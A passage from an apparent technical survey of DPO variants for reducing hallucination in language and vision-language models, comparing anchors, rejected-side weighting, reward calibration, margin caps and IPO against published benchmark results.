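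Without the anchor, the model still hallucinated far less than before training, but its general ability fell below the starting level, which tests for hallucination alone would have missed. Compared with the full method, removing the anchor made three hallucination measures slightly worse and one slightly better. The ablation results don't include how many real objects the descriptions covered, so the better score could also come from mentioning fewer objects.

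The anchor reduced the drop in LLaVA-Bench scores but did not prevent it. On complex questions, the score was 64.8 before training, 57.5 with the anchor and 48.5 without it. In a third round of training, the overall score fell to 53.2 even with the anchor. Small differences are also hard to interpret. For the version without the image comparison, Li and colleagues report both 19.3% and 17.0% for the same Object HalBench measure. Without the anchor it was 18.0%, so whether the anchor helped or hurt depends on which value is right.

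SymMPO reports the strongest result in the anchor's favour. On MMHal-Bench, which has 96 questions about images, removing the anchor raised the hallucination rate from 42.7% to 59.4%, or from 41 answers to 57. The rate before training was 56.2%, so training without the anchor appears not to have helped on this test. Accuracy on AMBER's questions also fell, from 82.6% to 79.5%. However, the score on MMStar, a broad test of image understanding, rose from 34.8 to 36.2, the opposite of the change in general ability in IRIS.

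Yet the anchor isn't always necessary. Liu, Song and colleagues also ran ordinary DPO, which has no anchor, on the same data. Its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was 49.0%, against 50.0% for mDPO, and it did better on Object HalBench, at 12.9% against 19.9%. The two methods also differ in the image term, so these comparisons don't isolate the anchor's effect. They are consistent with the idea that the anchor mainly offsets harm from the other terms in such losses.

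In *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Cosgrove, Grace and Wang (2026) applied mDPO to audio and removed each part of its loss in turn. They trained Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct to answer multiple-choice questions about recordings, using silence as the distorted input.

| Loss | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 56.0% |
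| All three parts | 71.4% |
| Without ordinary DPO | 70.4% |
| Without the comparison of real and distorted audio | 68.9% |
| Without the anchor | 64.0% |

The anchor mattered most, but the experimental setup favoured it. Each chosen response was a single letter, and each rejected response was a randomly picked wrong letter. Raising the probability of the right letter is therefore ordinary supervised training on the answer key, and removing DPO lowered accuracy by only one point. Cosgrove and colleagues did not test SFT alone, so the anchor may have helped by teaching the answers rather than by preventing displacement. The test also measured accuracy, and a wrong letter is at most a rough stand-in for a hallucination.

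### The main objection

The plain term keeps pushing the chosen response's probability towards 1. At a margin of 4, DPO's push on a chosen response has shrunk to 0.0018, while Pang and colleagues' term still adds 0.01 for a 100-token response. The push on each token weakens only as that token's probability approaches 1. Over several passes, the model can therefore memorise the names, dates and phrasing of the chosen text, including facts it didn't know before, and memorising those new facts can harm its knowledge of others. In Liu and colleagues' example, response a ends up with all the probability, so an equally good paraphrase of a would get none.

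The term also doesn't control which other outputs gain or lose probability. Where the chosen and rejected responses share a context, these side effects help. In the earlier four-answer example, one DPO step with the true answer as the chosen response left the most likely false answer with a probability of 0.523. Adding a likelihood push half the size of that step lowers it to 0.354, because raising one answer takes the most probability from its most likely competitor. But in a long rejected response, most of the downward pushes happen after text that doesn't appear in the chosen one. The likelihood term has no direct effect there, so squeezing can continue.

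The other two forms reduce the overfitting in different ways. DPO-Positive adds no pull while the chosen response is above its reference probability, so it is the least likely to make the model memorise the text. The anchor's pull fades gradually as the chosen response gains probability. With β at 0.1, its weight is 0.012 when the response has gained 20 units, about the same as the plain term's weight in this example, and 0.0007 at 50 units.

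The drawback of DPO-Positive's restraint is that it still allows the degenerate solutions Fisch and colleagues described, because its loss approaches zero as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. The plain likelihood term and the anchor rule those solutions out, but their optimum gives all the probability to the chosen response.

DPO-Positive can also fail to protect facts, because its penalty depends on the probability of the whole response, which can rise even when a key token becomes less likely. Suppose the stock phrases in a chosen response gain 10 nats of log-probability and a date loses 3. The whole response gains 7 nats, so the penalty is zero, although the date is now about 20 times less likely. The plain term and the anchor still push the date's logit up, and for any given weight, that push grows as the date becomes less likely.

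The effect of either term also depends on the chosen response's starting probability. If another model wrote the response and its log-probability starts at −200, keeping it there with DPO-Positive has little practical benefit, because the model is no more likely to give that answer than before. The plain likelihood term, meanwhile, trains the model towards unfamiliar text.

### Setting the coefficient

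No experiment compares all three forms on hallucination. The choice depends mostly on how much the developer trusts the chosen responses. The plain term suits short, checked answers that the model already gives sometimes. DPO-Positive or the anchor is safer for responses that come from another model or contain unchecked details, because the aim is to keep the response's probability from falling rather than to make the model memorize it.

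1. **Find out whether the code sums or averages the log-probability.** For a 200-token response, the same coefficient is 200 times stronger with a sum. Averaging also gives each response the same total weight, whatever its length.
2. **Compare the plain term with DPO's initial push, β/2.** Pang and colleagues tried coefficients of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 with averaging. For 200-token responses and β at 0.1, that range is 2.5% to 20% of the initial push, which is a reasonable range to search. RPO's 1% is a cautious starting point.
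3. **For DPO-Positive, start with a λ of about 5 and watch both responses.** If the chosen response keeps falling while the rejected one falls more than 1 + λ times as fast, training is buying back the penalty. Raise λ, or stop earlier.
4. **For the anchor, start with δ at 0 and a weight of 1.** The most that the chosen response can lose before the total loss exceeds its starting value is then about 1.1/β units, or 11 units at β = 0.1 and 110 at β = 0.01. With a small β, the anchor needs a larger weight to give the same protection.
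5. **Pick the setting by its answers, not by the chosen log-probability.** A larger coefficient almost always raises that number, yet in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment an SFT term raised it and still restored fewer refusals than filtering did. Alongside the factual tests, include a test of general ability, since IRIS without its anchor failed only there.
6. **Run SFT alone on the chosen responses as a control.** If it does as well as the combined loss, the benefit comes from imitation, and the rejected responses add risk for no gain.
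7. **Log the tokens that carry the facts separately.** If names and dates lose probability while the whole response gains, increase the weight on those tokens or shorten the chosen responses to the part that matters.

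## Weighting the two sides and the individual pairs

A likelihood term protects the chosen response by pushing it up harder. A developer can also push the rejected response down less hard, or make some pairs count for more than others. Papers call both of these weighting, but they correct different faults. With any loss built from the two log-probabilities, a training step on one pair moves the model's parameters in the direction

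v⁺ ∇log π(y⁺ | x) − v⁻ ∇log π(y⁻ | x)

where v⁺ and v⁻ set the strength of the two pushes. In DPO, both equal β(1 − a). A weight on the rejected side lowers v⁻ relative to v⁺, which changes the direction of the step. A weight on the whole pair multiplies both by the same number, so the pair pulls the model the same way as before, only harder or more gently. If a pair's own update lowers the probability of its chosen response, no positive weight on the whole pair can reverse that.

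### A constant factor on the rejected response

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's change by a factor f just below 1:

loss = −log σ(β[Δ⁺ − fΔ⁻])

∇loss = −β(1 − a_f)[∇log π(y⁺ | x) − f ∇log π(y⁻ | x)]

Here a_f is the sigmoid of β[Δ⁺ − fΔ⁻]. When f is 0.95, the push on the chosen response is about 5% stronger than the push on the rejected one. The difference is much larger in DPO-Positive, where the push on the chosen response is six times as strong as the push on the rejected one when λ is 5 and the penalty is active.

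Even a small change in f matters, because the DPO loss stays the same when both responses lose the same amount of log-probability. Suppose β is 0.1 and both lose 100 units. The DPO loss stays at 0.693. With f at 0.95, the loss rises to 0.974, which penalizes the joint fall. With f at 1.05, the loss drops to 0.474, so training can lower it just by making both responses less likely. Yang and colleagues tried 1.05 with Llama-3-8B, and the model soon produced unreadable text.

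They also compared a step with factor f to a step of DPO. The factor changes the chosen response's log-probability by an extra amount proportional to (1 − f) g⁺·g⁻, where g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, and changes the gap between the two by an extra amount proportional to (1 − f)(g⁺·g⁻ − |g⁻|²). On UltraFeedback test pairs, g⁺·g⁻ was positive for 71.4% and g⁺·g⁻ − |g⁻|² was negative for 81.7%. So for most pairs, lowering f below 1 leaves the chosen response with a higher log-probability than a DPO step would, but makes the gap smaller. The formulas omit the difference between the two losses' sigmoid factors, so they strictly apply only to the first step. They also omit the effects that pairs have on each other.

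In training, lowering f from 0.95 to 0.5 made the chosen responses more likely, but the model gave a positive margin to fewer held-out pairs. At 0.99, the chosen responses were already visibly more likely than under DPO, and the margins barely changed. The table shows MT-Bench scores, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
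| f = 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| f = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| DPO (f = 1) | 6.51 | 6.88 |

Halving the weight on the rejected response clearly hurt both models. The differences in score between weights of 0.8 and 1 show no consistent pattern and could be noise. At 0.95, the tokens of held-out chosen responses were on average about four times as likely as under DPO (a perplexity of 4.5 against 19.0), yet neither model scored higher than with DPO.

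In a separate comparison, a judge model preferred DPO-Shift's responses to DPO's when f was close to 1. But the judge was given the dataset's reference answer and had to consider how close each response was to it. This favours any method that raises the probability of chosen responses. None of these tests measured hallucination.

### How strong each push should be

The right factor depends on the pair. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, derive the range of v⁺/v⁻ in which a small step lowers the rejected response without lowering the chosen one. The chosen response's log-probability changes at the rate v⁺|g⁺|² − v⁻ g⁺·g⁻, which must not be negative. The rejected response's changes at the rate v⁺ g⁺·g⁻ − v⁻|g⁻|², which must not be positive. Let ρ be the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and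 0 if they are unrelated. When ρ is positive, as it usually is, the two conditions together give:

ρ|g⁻|/|g⁺| ≤ v⁺/v⁻ ≤ |g⁻|/(ρ|g⁺|)

The paper calls this range the disentanglement band. Suppose the rejected response's gradient is twice as long as the chosen one's and ρ is 0.6. The band then runs from 1.2 to 3.33. DPO's ratio is always 1, so the chosen response loses probability. DPO-Shift at 0.95 has a ratio of 1.05, which is still too low. At 0.8, its ratio is 1.25, which is just inside the band. A ratio of 6 would be too high and would make both responses more likely.

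If the two gradients had the same length, DPO's ratio of 1 would lie in the middle of the band. A pair's own DPO update lowers the chosen response only if the rejected gradient is more than 1/ρ times as long as the chosen one. Long or very unlikely rejected responses tend to have long gradients, so this agrees with the earlier evidence about which pairs are dangerous. When the responses are nearly identical, ρ approaches 1 and the band shrinks to a point, so weighting alone can do little.

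To stay in the band, Chen, Wu and colleagues propose reward calibration. The target is the band's centre on a logarithmic scale, |g⁻|/|g⁺|, where the two pushes have equal size. In the example, the target ratio is 2, so reward calibration multiplies v⁺ by √2 and divides v⁻ by √2. This changes the gradients but not the value of the loss. To save computation, the method measures gradient lengths only in the output layer or the last adapter layers, and it averages the ratios over recent steps. Reward calibration raised training time on Mistral-7B from about 11 hours to 11.4.

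Because of the averaging, individual pairs can still fall outside the band. The condition also covers each pair in isolation, while in Ren's account much of the drop in the chosen response's probability comes from the rejected responses in all the other pairs. Even so, in experiments with several losses and model sizes, runs with reward calibration more often kept the chosen response's probability up.

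On Mistral-7B, reward calibration raised DPO's average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning from 24.3 to 36.4, but the uncalibrated model had apparently broken down. It scored 22.7% on ARC, a set of mostly four-option science questions, which is below chance. Its scores on ARC and two other benchmarks were also identical to those of another method's failed run, which scored 0% on both mathematics tests. Five other losses reached about 36 without calibration. On Qwen2.5-7B, where DPO trained normally, calibration raised the average only from 44.8 to 45.3. These experiments did not test hallucination either.

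### ACPO: a penalty that relaxes

*ACPO* (March 2026) varies the factor during training. Write r⁺ for βΔ⁺ and r⁻ for βΔ⁻. The method sets a target margin τ in proportion to the combined length of the two responses, and solves for the factor α that would meet it exactly:

τ = 0.1 × (number of tokens in both responses)

α = (r⁺ − τ)/r⁻

loss = −log σ(r⁺ − αr⁻)

In the experiments, α was limited to between 0.3 and 0.95. If the rejected response has lost probability, α stays at 0.95 while the margin is below the target, and the loss is the same as DPO-Shift's with a factor of 0.95. Once the margin passes the target, α shrinks, giving the rejected response less weight.

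The code recomputes α during training but uses a stop-gradient to treat it as a constant when calculating the gradient. Without the stop-gradient, r⁺ − αr⁻ would equal τ whatever the model did, so the pair would have no gradient between the two limits.

The paper understates two consequences of the formula. First, with 100 tokens in each response, τ is 20, and at that margin the sigmoid factor is about 0.000000002. The relaxation therefore comes too late to matter for long answers and mainly affects short ones. Second, if the rejected response has gained probability, r⁻ is positive. If r⁺ is still below τ, α comes out negative and the limit sets it to 0.3, so the method pushes least against rejected responses that are becoming more likely. The paper assumes that r⁻ is negative, which is typical later in training but not always true at the start.

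The experiments used two InternVL3 models, which answer questions about images. POPE questions are about whether particular objects are in an image, and higher scores are better.

| Training | POPE, 14B model | POPE, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 88.48 | 88.80 |
| DPO | 86.89 | 86.85 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 89.00 | 86.87 |
| ACPO | 89.22 | 89.32 |

DPO lowered the score of both models by almost two points, and ACPO raised it by less than one. On the 14B model, the constant factor did nearly as well, so only the smaller model clearly benefited from the changing factor. ACPO also had the best score among the methods compared, 70.0, on HallusionBench, which tests models with misleading images and questions.

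The paper's curves don't establish its claim that displacement is a primary cause of hallucination in such models. Under DPO, the POPE score fell even though the chosen responses ended up more likely on average than at the start. They gained probability overall in both runs, but their reward ended near +10 under ACPO and near +2 under DPO, with a slightly larger margin under ACPO. The training set of about 320,000 pairs is also proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment or check what the model learned from the pairs.

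### Cooling easy negatives

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, target the squeezing effect directly by weakening the push on rejected responses that are already unlikely. They call these easy negatives. Their loss, CW-DPO, replaces DPO-Shift's constant f with a cooling weight:

w = σ((average log-probability per token of y⁻ − floor)/T)

The floor sets what counts as unlikely, and T sets how gradually the weight changes around it. With a floor of −3 and T at 0.5, a rejected response averaging −1 per token gets a weight of 0.98, and one averaging −5 gets 0.02. Although the method sorts pairs by difficulty, the weight applies only to the rejected side. As the weight approaches zero, the loss approaches −log σ(βΔ⁺), which is the mDPO anchor with δ at 0. Training on an easy pair therefore only pushes up the probability of the chosen response, with the usual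 risk of memorising it.

In a test on image captions, ordinary DPO often gave the top token a probability above 80%, while CW-DPO kept it around 50% to 60%. Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.12 to 0.25 with DPO and was 0.08 to 0.10 with CW-DPO. Of the weighting experiments, this one comes closest to testing for confident errors, though it doesn't count false statements.

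The cooling weight seems to contribute little by itself. On CIDEr, a measure of overlap with human captions, the full method scored 142.6. Replacing the cooling weight with a constant lowered this to 141.5, while skipping the special SFT stage before DPO lowered it to 137.6. The cooling weight may have had little effect because GPT-4o made the rejected captions by slightly changing the chosen ones, so few of them would have been easy negatives.

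The formula for the SFT stage penalizes rejected responses when they are too likely, but not when they are very unlikely. This doesn't match the paper's description of the stage as keeping rejected responses from becoming too unlikely, so the stage should also be checked before anyone copies it.

### F-DPO: correcting and stressing factual pairs

A weight on the rejected side can't help if the chosen response is false, because the upward push then favours the false answer. F-DPO, which Chaduvula and colleagues developed, therefore starts with the swap described earlier, so that a false response is never chosen over a factual one. It then changes the loss for pairs whose two responses have different factual labels:

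loss = −log σ(β[Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ − λ])

When both responses have the same label, λ drops out and the loss is ordinary DPO. The main experiments set λ to 100. If β is 0.1, a pair with different labels starts with a push of nearly 0.1 on each side, compared with 0.05 in DPO. The push stays near that level until the gap between the responses approaches 100 units, so the added margin acts as a large weight on the whole pair.

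The training set had 45,000 pairs. In 20,000 of them, only the chosen response was factual. Some false responses came from a model that was asked to insert two or three plausible errors into a correct answer. The table shows hallucination rates on held-out prompts for each part of the method alone and for both together.

| Model | Swapping only | Added margin only | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
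| Qwen3-8B | 28.0% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 17.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 26.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% |

For Qwen3-8B, F-DPO reduced the rate from 42.4% before training to 8.4%, compared with 30.2% after ordinary DPO. Most of that reduction came from the added margin, while for Gemma-2-9B swapping alone was slightly better than the full method. The results with only the added margin are identical for Qwen3-8B and Qwen2-7B on all three measures, so one row may be a copying error. For Gemma-2-2B, the smallest Gemma model, F-DPO raised the rate from 9.8% to 11.6%.

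The large gain for Qwen3-8B did not carry over to AlpacaEval, where its hallucination rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0% (from about 14 answers to 24) and its helpfulness score fell from 8.21 to 8.00 out of 10. On the held-out prompts, its helpfulness had risen from 4.76 to 7.07. GPT-4o-mini had rated 49% of Qwen3-8B's original answers to those prompts as inadequate, compared with 11% for the older Qwen2-7B, so part of the gain may come from fixing some other problem with its answers. Across all seven models, the AlpacaEval hallucination rate fell in four and rose in three, though two of the rises were only 0.1 points.

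Better evidence for the method comes from TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which have fixed answers. Qwen2.5-14B's score on them rose from 50.0% to 58.5%, whereas ordinary DPO had lowered it.

GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the answers, so a model could score higher by learning what this judge accepts. The labelling prompt also told GPT-4o-mini to mark vague, incomplete or unverifiable responses as not factual, so some pairs train the model to be thorough or cautious rather than truthful.

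F-DPO does nothing to keep the chosen response's probability from falling, because it still pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with equal weight. By requiring a much larger gap between them, it could even make displacement worse. Chaduvula and colleagues plot reward margins, which grow with λ but can't show whether the chosen response's probability fell.

### DA-DPO: letting easy pairs finish early

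Most pairs have no factual labels. *DA-DPO* instead weights them by difficulty, because DPO on image data widened the margins of easy pairs much faster than those of hard ones. Two existing models estimate the difficulty of each pair. CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image, compares the two responses with the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B compares their log-probabilities. A large gap in favour of the chosen response counts as easy. The method converts both gaps into ranks between 0 and 1, averages them with weights, and adds 1 to get a factor b:

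loss = −log σ(b·m)

The method pushes easy pairs harder than DPO does at first, then eases off sooner as their margin m grows. The hardest pairs have b near 1, which is ordinary DPO, and the easiest have b near 2, which doubles the push at the start. The push on the easiest pairs drops below DPO's once m passes about 0.88, and at a margin of 4 it is about 27 times weaker.

The table shows results on AMBER, where coverage is the share of an image's objects that the description mentions.

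| Model | Hallucinated responses, before | After DPO | After DA-DPO | Coverage, before | After DPO | After DA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.4% | 35.7% | 28.0% | 51.0% | 58.4% | 57.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 33.9% | 45.7% | 32.2% | 52.4% | 61.9% | 59.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 70.4% | 59.0% | 51.8% | 74.8% | 66.5% | 64.1% |

Coverage stayed well above its starting level for the two LLaVA-1.5 models, so describing less does not explain why they hallucinated less. DA-DPO also preserved general ability better than DPO. On SEED-Bench, a broad test of image understanding, LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 66.1% to 57.8% with DPO but only to 64.8% with DA-DPO. Deleting the easiest quarter of the pairs didn't work as well, leaving hallucinations in 37.8% of AMBER responses.

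The factor b averages about 1.5, so DA-DPO also raises the average β from 0.2 to about 0.3. A developer should therefore compare DA-DPO with ordinary DPO at β = 0.3 to see whether the difficulty scores add anything beyond the higher β. LLaVA's score sums log-probabilities over tokens, so a pair can look easy just because its rejected response is long.

Hard pairs aren't always the most useful either. When the researchers split the data into quarters by LLaVA's difficulty estimates and ran DPO on each separately, the hardest quarter gave the highest hallucination rate on AMBER, 35.4%, and the second-easiest gave the lowest, 30.5%. They suspect that some of the hardest pairs are mislabeled, for example with rejected answers that are actually correct, in which case any method that gives hard pairs more weight would also give these errors more weight.

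### One pair under each loss

In the familiar pair, the chosen response has lost 10 units of log-probability and the rejected one has lost 50, with β at 0.1. In ordinary DPO, the margin is 4 and each side gets a push of 0.0018. With DPO-Shift at 0.9, the quantity inside the sigmoid is 0.1 × (−10 + 45) = 3.5, and its sigmoid is 0.971. The push on the chosen response is 0.1 × (1 − 0.971) = 0.0029, and the push on the rejected one is 0.9 × 0.0029 = 0.0026.

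The table adds the other methods. It assumes 10 tokens per response for ACPO, a rejected gradient twice as long as the chosen one for reward calibration, and the easiest possible pair for DA-DPO.

| Method | Inside the sigmoid | Loss | Push on chosen | Push on rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.0 | 0.018 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.9 | 3.5 | 0.030 | 0.0029 | 0.0026 |
| Reward calibration | 4.0 | 0.018 | 0.0025 | 0.0013 |
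| ACPO | 2.0 | 0.127 | 0.0119 | 0.0072 |
| CW-DPO, cooling weight 0.02 | −0.9 | 1.241 | 0.0711 | 0.0014 |
| F-DPO, λ = 100, labels differ | −6.0 | 6.002 | 0.0998 | 0.0998 |
| DA-DPO | 8.0 | 0.0003 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |

DPO-Shift and ACPO push harder against the rejected response here than DPO does, although both are meant to weaken that push. Their factor sits inside the sigmoid, so it lowers the measured margin and keeps the pair active for longer. They improve the balance between the two sides but don't necessarily reduce squeezing. Reward calibration avoids the stronger push because it leaves the sigmoid unchanged. A small cooling weight also avoids it, because it shrinks the push against the rejected response enough to outweigh the effect of the lower margin.

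### The case for keeping the rejected signal

The rejected-side weights are all based on the assumption that pushing against rejected responses does more harm than good beyond some point. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decoupling Contrastive Decoding* that rejected responses carry most of the useful information. They reason that SFT has taught the model what good answers look like before preference training starts, but the model has never learned to recognise its own typical errors.

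They test this by learning from the two sides separately. A model that reads images has a projector, a small component that turns image features into input for the language model. They train one copy of it on the chosen responses and another on the rejected ones, both with the ordinary SFT loss. The second copy learns to make the model hallucinate. When the model answers a question, it computes logits with both copies and combines them:

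final logit = (1 + k) × logit with chosen projector − k × logit with rejected projector

Suppose k is 1. If "cat" has a logit of 4 with the first projector and 3 with the second, its final logit is 5. If "dog" has 3 and 5, its final logit is 1. The model thus avoids words that have higher logits with the error-prone copy than with the first projector. Training never pushes any response down, so neither displacement nor squeezing can arise in the usual way. However, every token takes two computations.

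In the ablation, training only the rejected copy noticeably reduced hallucination, while training only on chosen responses barely helped. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 with RLHF-V, a set of human-corrected image descriptions.

| Training | HallusionBench | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 70% | 30.2 |
| DPO | 38.1 | 65% | 33.3 |
| Rejected responses only | 40.4 | 70% | 33.0 |
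| Both, separately | between 40 and 41 | 69% | 34.5 |

Training on rejected responses alone raised the HallusionBench score, which DPO had lowered, but it left the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench unchanged, while DPO reduced it. The ablation also changes more than the training data. The version trained on rejected responses subtracts the logits of an error-prone copy of the model at every token, while the version trained only on chosen responses has no such copy. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the subtraction rather than from the rejected responses themselves.

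Other evidence still supports giving rejected responses substantial weight. DPO-Shift scored clearly worse with f at 0.5, and in Pang and colleagues' mathematics experiments, training on correct solutions with SFT alone did worse than also contrasting them with incorrect ones. Rejected responses that the model might produce seem worth keeping at nearly full weight. The case for a low weight is strongest for responses that are already very unlikely, since pushing them down further teaches the model little and causes the most squeezing.

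### Matching the method to the fault

| Fault | Method to try first | Main limit of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Labels favour false answers | Swap the responses, then consider F-DPO's added margin | The same model labelled the data and graded the answers |
| Both responses lose probability | Reward calibration, or DPO-Shift with f from 0.8 to 0.95 | No hallucination tests |
| Rejected responses are already very unlikely and the top tokens keep gaining | Cooling weight | Image models only, and a small separate effect |
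| DPO makes short answers about images less accurate | ACPO, with DPO-Shift as a control | Proprietary training pairs |
| Easy pairs dominate and general ability falls | DA-DPO, with a larger β as a control | Image models only, and difficulty scores that depend on CLIP and LLaVA |
| The language model itself must stay unchanged | Separate projectors for the two sides | Mixed results, and two computations per token |

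Checking the labels comes first, because every other method in the table assumes they are correct. If a chosen response is false, reward calibration or a cooling weight would protect the falsehood. A developer without factual labels can have people check a few hundred pairs, and can use one judge for the labelling and a different one for the final test.

Of these methods, only F-DPO has direct results on hallucination in text models, and it changes the labels and how strongly training pushes the two responses apart, rather than the balance between the chosen and rejected sides. Developers who want to reduce hallucination in a text model by rebalancing the two sides therefore have to test this on their own questions. A useful first test would compare ordinary DPO, DPO-Shift at 0.9, and reward calibration on the same corrected pairs.

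## Limiting the margin and the drift from the starting model

Reweighting changes how strongly training pushes on each response, while other remedies limit how far training can move the model. Some stop the margin between a pair's chosen and rejected responses from growing past a set point. Others change the penalty for drifting from the starting model, how the optimiser takes its steps, or how SFT and DPO share the model's weights. The limits that are easiest to apply need no new method, only fewer passes through the data, a lower learning rate, or a different β.

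### Near-certain preferences and IPO

A larger β strengthens the pull towards the reference model, but it doesn't stop DPO from widening the margin without limit, for reasons given in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar et al., 2024).

If raters prefer the chosen response in a share q of comparisons, the DPO loss is lowest when the margin is ln(q/(1 − q)). The log-probability gap, Δ⁺ − Δ⁻, is then this margin divided by β. As q approaches 1, the gap grows without limit for any finite β. Most pairs have a single label, so their observed q is 1.

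Azar and colleagues' alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), gives the gap a target:

loss = (Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ − 1/(2τ))²

The constant τ plays the role of β. The best gap is now (2q − 1)/(2τ), which never exceeds 1/(2τ).

| Share preferring the chosen response | Best gap, DPO, β = 0.1 | Best gap, DPO, β = 1 | Best gap, IPO, τ = 0.1 | Best gap, IPO, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13.9 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
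| 99% | 46.0 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 0.49 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 5.0 | 0.50 |

If a pair overshoots its target, the IPO gradient changes sign and brings the two responses closer together again.

A finite gap doesn't fix the level of either response. With τ at 0.1, a pair meets the target exactly if the chosen response has lost 100 units of log-probability and the rejected one has lost 105. Until a pair reaches its target, its IPO update moves the model in the same direction as its DPO update, so if the DPO update lowers the chosen response's probability, the IPO update will too. Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO, much as with DPO.

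### A cap that depends on uncertainty

Huang and colleagues first tried to catch confident errors at the moment of answering, for example by asking the model to admit doubt or by sampling several answers. Settings that kept at least 97% of the correct answers removed at most 8.3% of the confident errors. They then changed the training loss instead. Their method, bounded dynamic margin DPO (BDM-DPO), caps the margin m:

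loss = −log σ(min(m, M))

M = M₀ exp(−γH/ln V)

H is the entropy of the reference model's first-token prediction for the prompt, and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The highest possible entropy is ln V, so H/ln V lies between 0 and 1. The main text uses M₀ = 3.8 and γ = 1.

When the reference model is certain, its entropy H is 0 and the cap is 3.8. With an entropy of 1.65 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, ln V is 10.37, the exponential is 0.853 and the cap is about 3.2. The paper reports an entropy of 1.65 for Qwen3-8B, which has a larger vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and therefore a cap of 3.3. If the reference model gave every token the same probability, the cap would fall only to 1.4.

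Once a pair's margin reaches its cap, the pair contributes no gradient. Updates from other pairs can still push the margin past the cap, and unlike IPO, the method doesn't bring it back down.

When the margin reaches 3.8, DPO's gradient is already small, because the factor 1 − σ(m) that scales it has fallen from 0.5 at the start to about 0.02. The cap removes only this remaining gradient, which should matter little in a short run but may matter more in a long one, as small updates accumulate. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW can also increase the effect of these small gradients, because they divide each update by the recent size of the gradients, so the steps shrink less than the gradients do.

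### The ten-pass test

The results fit that expectation. Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs for ten passes, with and without the cap, and tested it on their 22,267 factual questions.

| Passes | Confident errors, DPO | Confident errors, capped | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,615 | 1,615 | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
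| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

The cap prevented 39 confident errors (2.4%) after one pass and 850 (35%) after eight, when the model also kept its accuracy. The effect between those points is uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent for the second, third and fifth passes. For DPO after three passes, one table gives 1,890 confident errors, while another gives a rate that implies about 2,046.

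The cap also seems to have made the remaining errors easier to detect. With the cap, the entropy of the final prediction was higher for a false confident answer than for a true one 78% of the time, compared with 62% after ordinary DPO. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the capped model scored 62.7% after ten passes and the DPO model scored 61.8%.

Making the cap depend on entropy added very little over a fixed cap. In a pilot with 2,000 questions, the model made 140 confident errors before training and 153 after one pass of DPO. With a fixed cap it made 142, and with nine entropy-based settings the count was between 138 and 143. Parts of the appendix use 3.0 and 2.0 for M₀ and γ instead of 3.8 and 1.0, but the pilot suggests that the choice hardly matters. A developer could reasonably start with the fixed cap, which is simpler.

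After one pass, the cap reduced confident errors by 2% to 11% in two Mistral and two LLaMA checkpoints but increased them by 3.4% in Qwen3-8B.

### The gap in the theory

Huang and colleagues present the cap as a consequence of a theorem. They prove that widening the margin on training pairs always lowers the DPO loss, but they assume, without proving it, that a wider margin makes the model's top token more dominant.

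That assumption can fail. Suppose the chosen answer and some third answer each have a probability of 0.45 and the rejected answer has 0.10. If training drives the rejected answer towards zero and the other two split its probability equally, the margin grows without limit while the two leading answers stay tied, each approaching 0.50. The proof also doesn't cover how training on some prompts affects answers to other questions. Only one test question overlapped with the training pairs, so any effect on the rest has to come through weights that the questions share.

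The proof also assumes that the reference model's prediction is almost uniform over the vocabulary when it doesn't know a fact. For Mistral-7B, that would mean an entropy near 10.4, but its average entropy on the test questions was 0.9.

The paper confusingly uses the number 3.8 for two quantities. The cap applies to the reward margin, which starts at 0. With β at 0.1, a reward margin of 3.8 lets the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities grow by 38. The paper also notes that the gap between the capped model's two highest first-token logits stays below 3.8, but that gap was already 3.61 before DPO. The number of confident errors did not always rise with the logit gap. Between the eighth and tenth passes of DPO, the gap grew from 4.38 to 4.51 while confident errors fell by 272.

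The case for the cap therefore rests on the experiments, mainly on one long run with one model. The experiments also don't test whether people or a judge model still prefer the capped model's answers. That matters to anyone using DPO, because a cap that prevented most of the learning would also prevent most of the harm.

### A drift penalty with its minimum at 1

Capping the margin leaves the drift penalty behind DPO unchanged. That penalty depends on t log t, which is smallest when t, the ratio of a response's new probability to its reference probability, is about 0.37. Pipano and colleagues ask which other functions could take its place. For a penalty function f with slope f′, the loss becomes:

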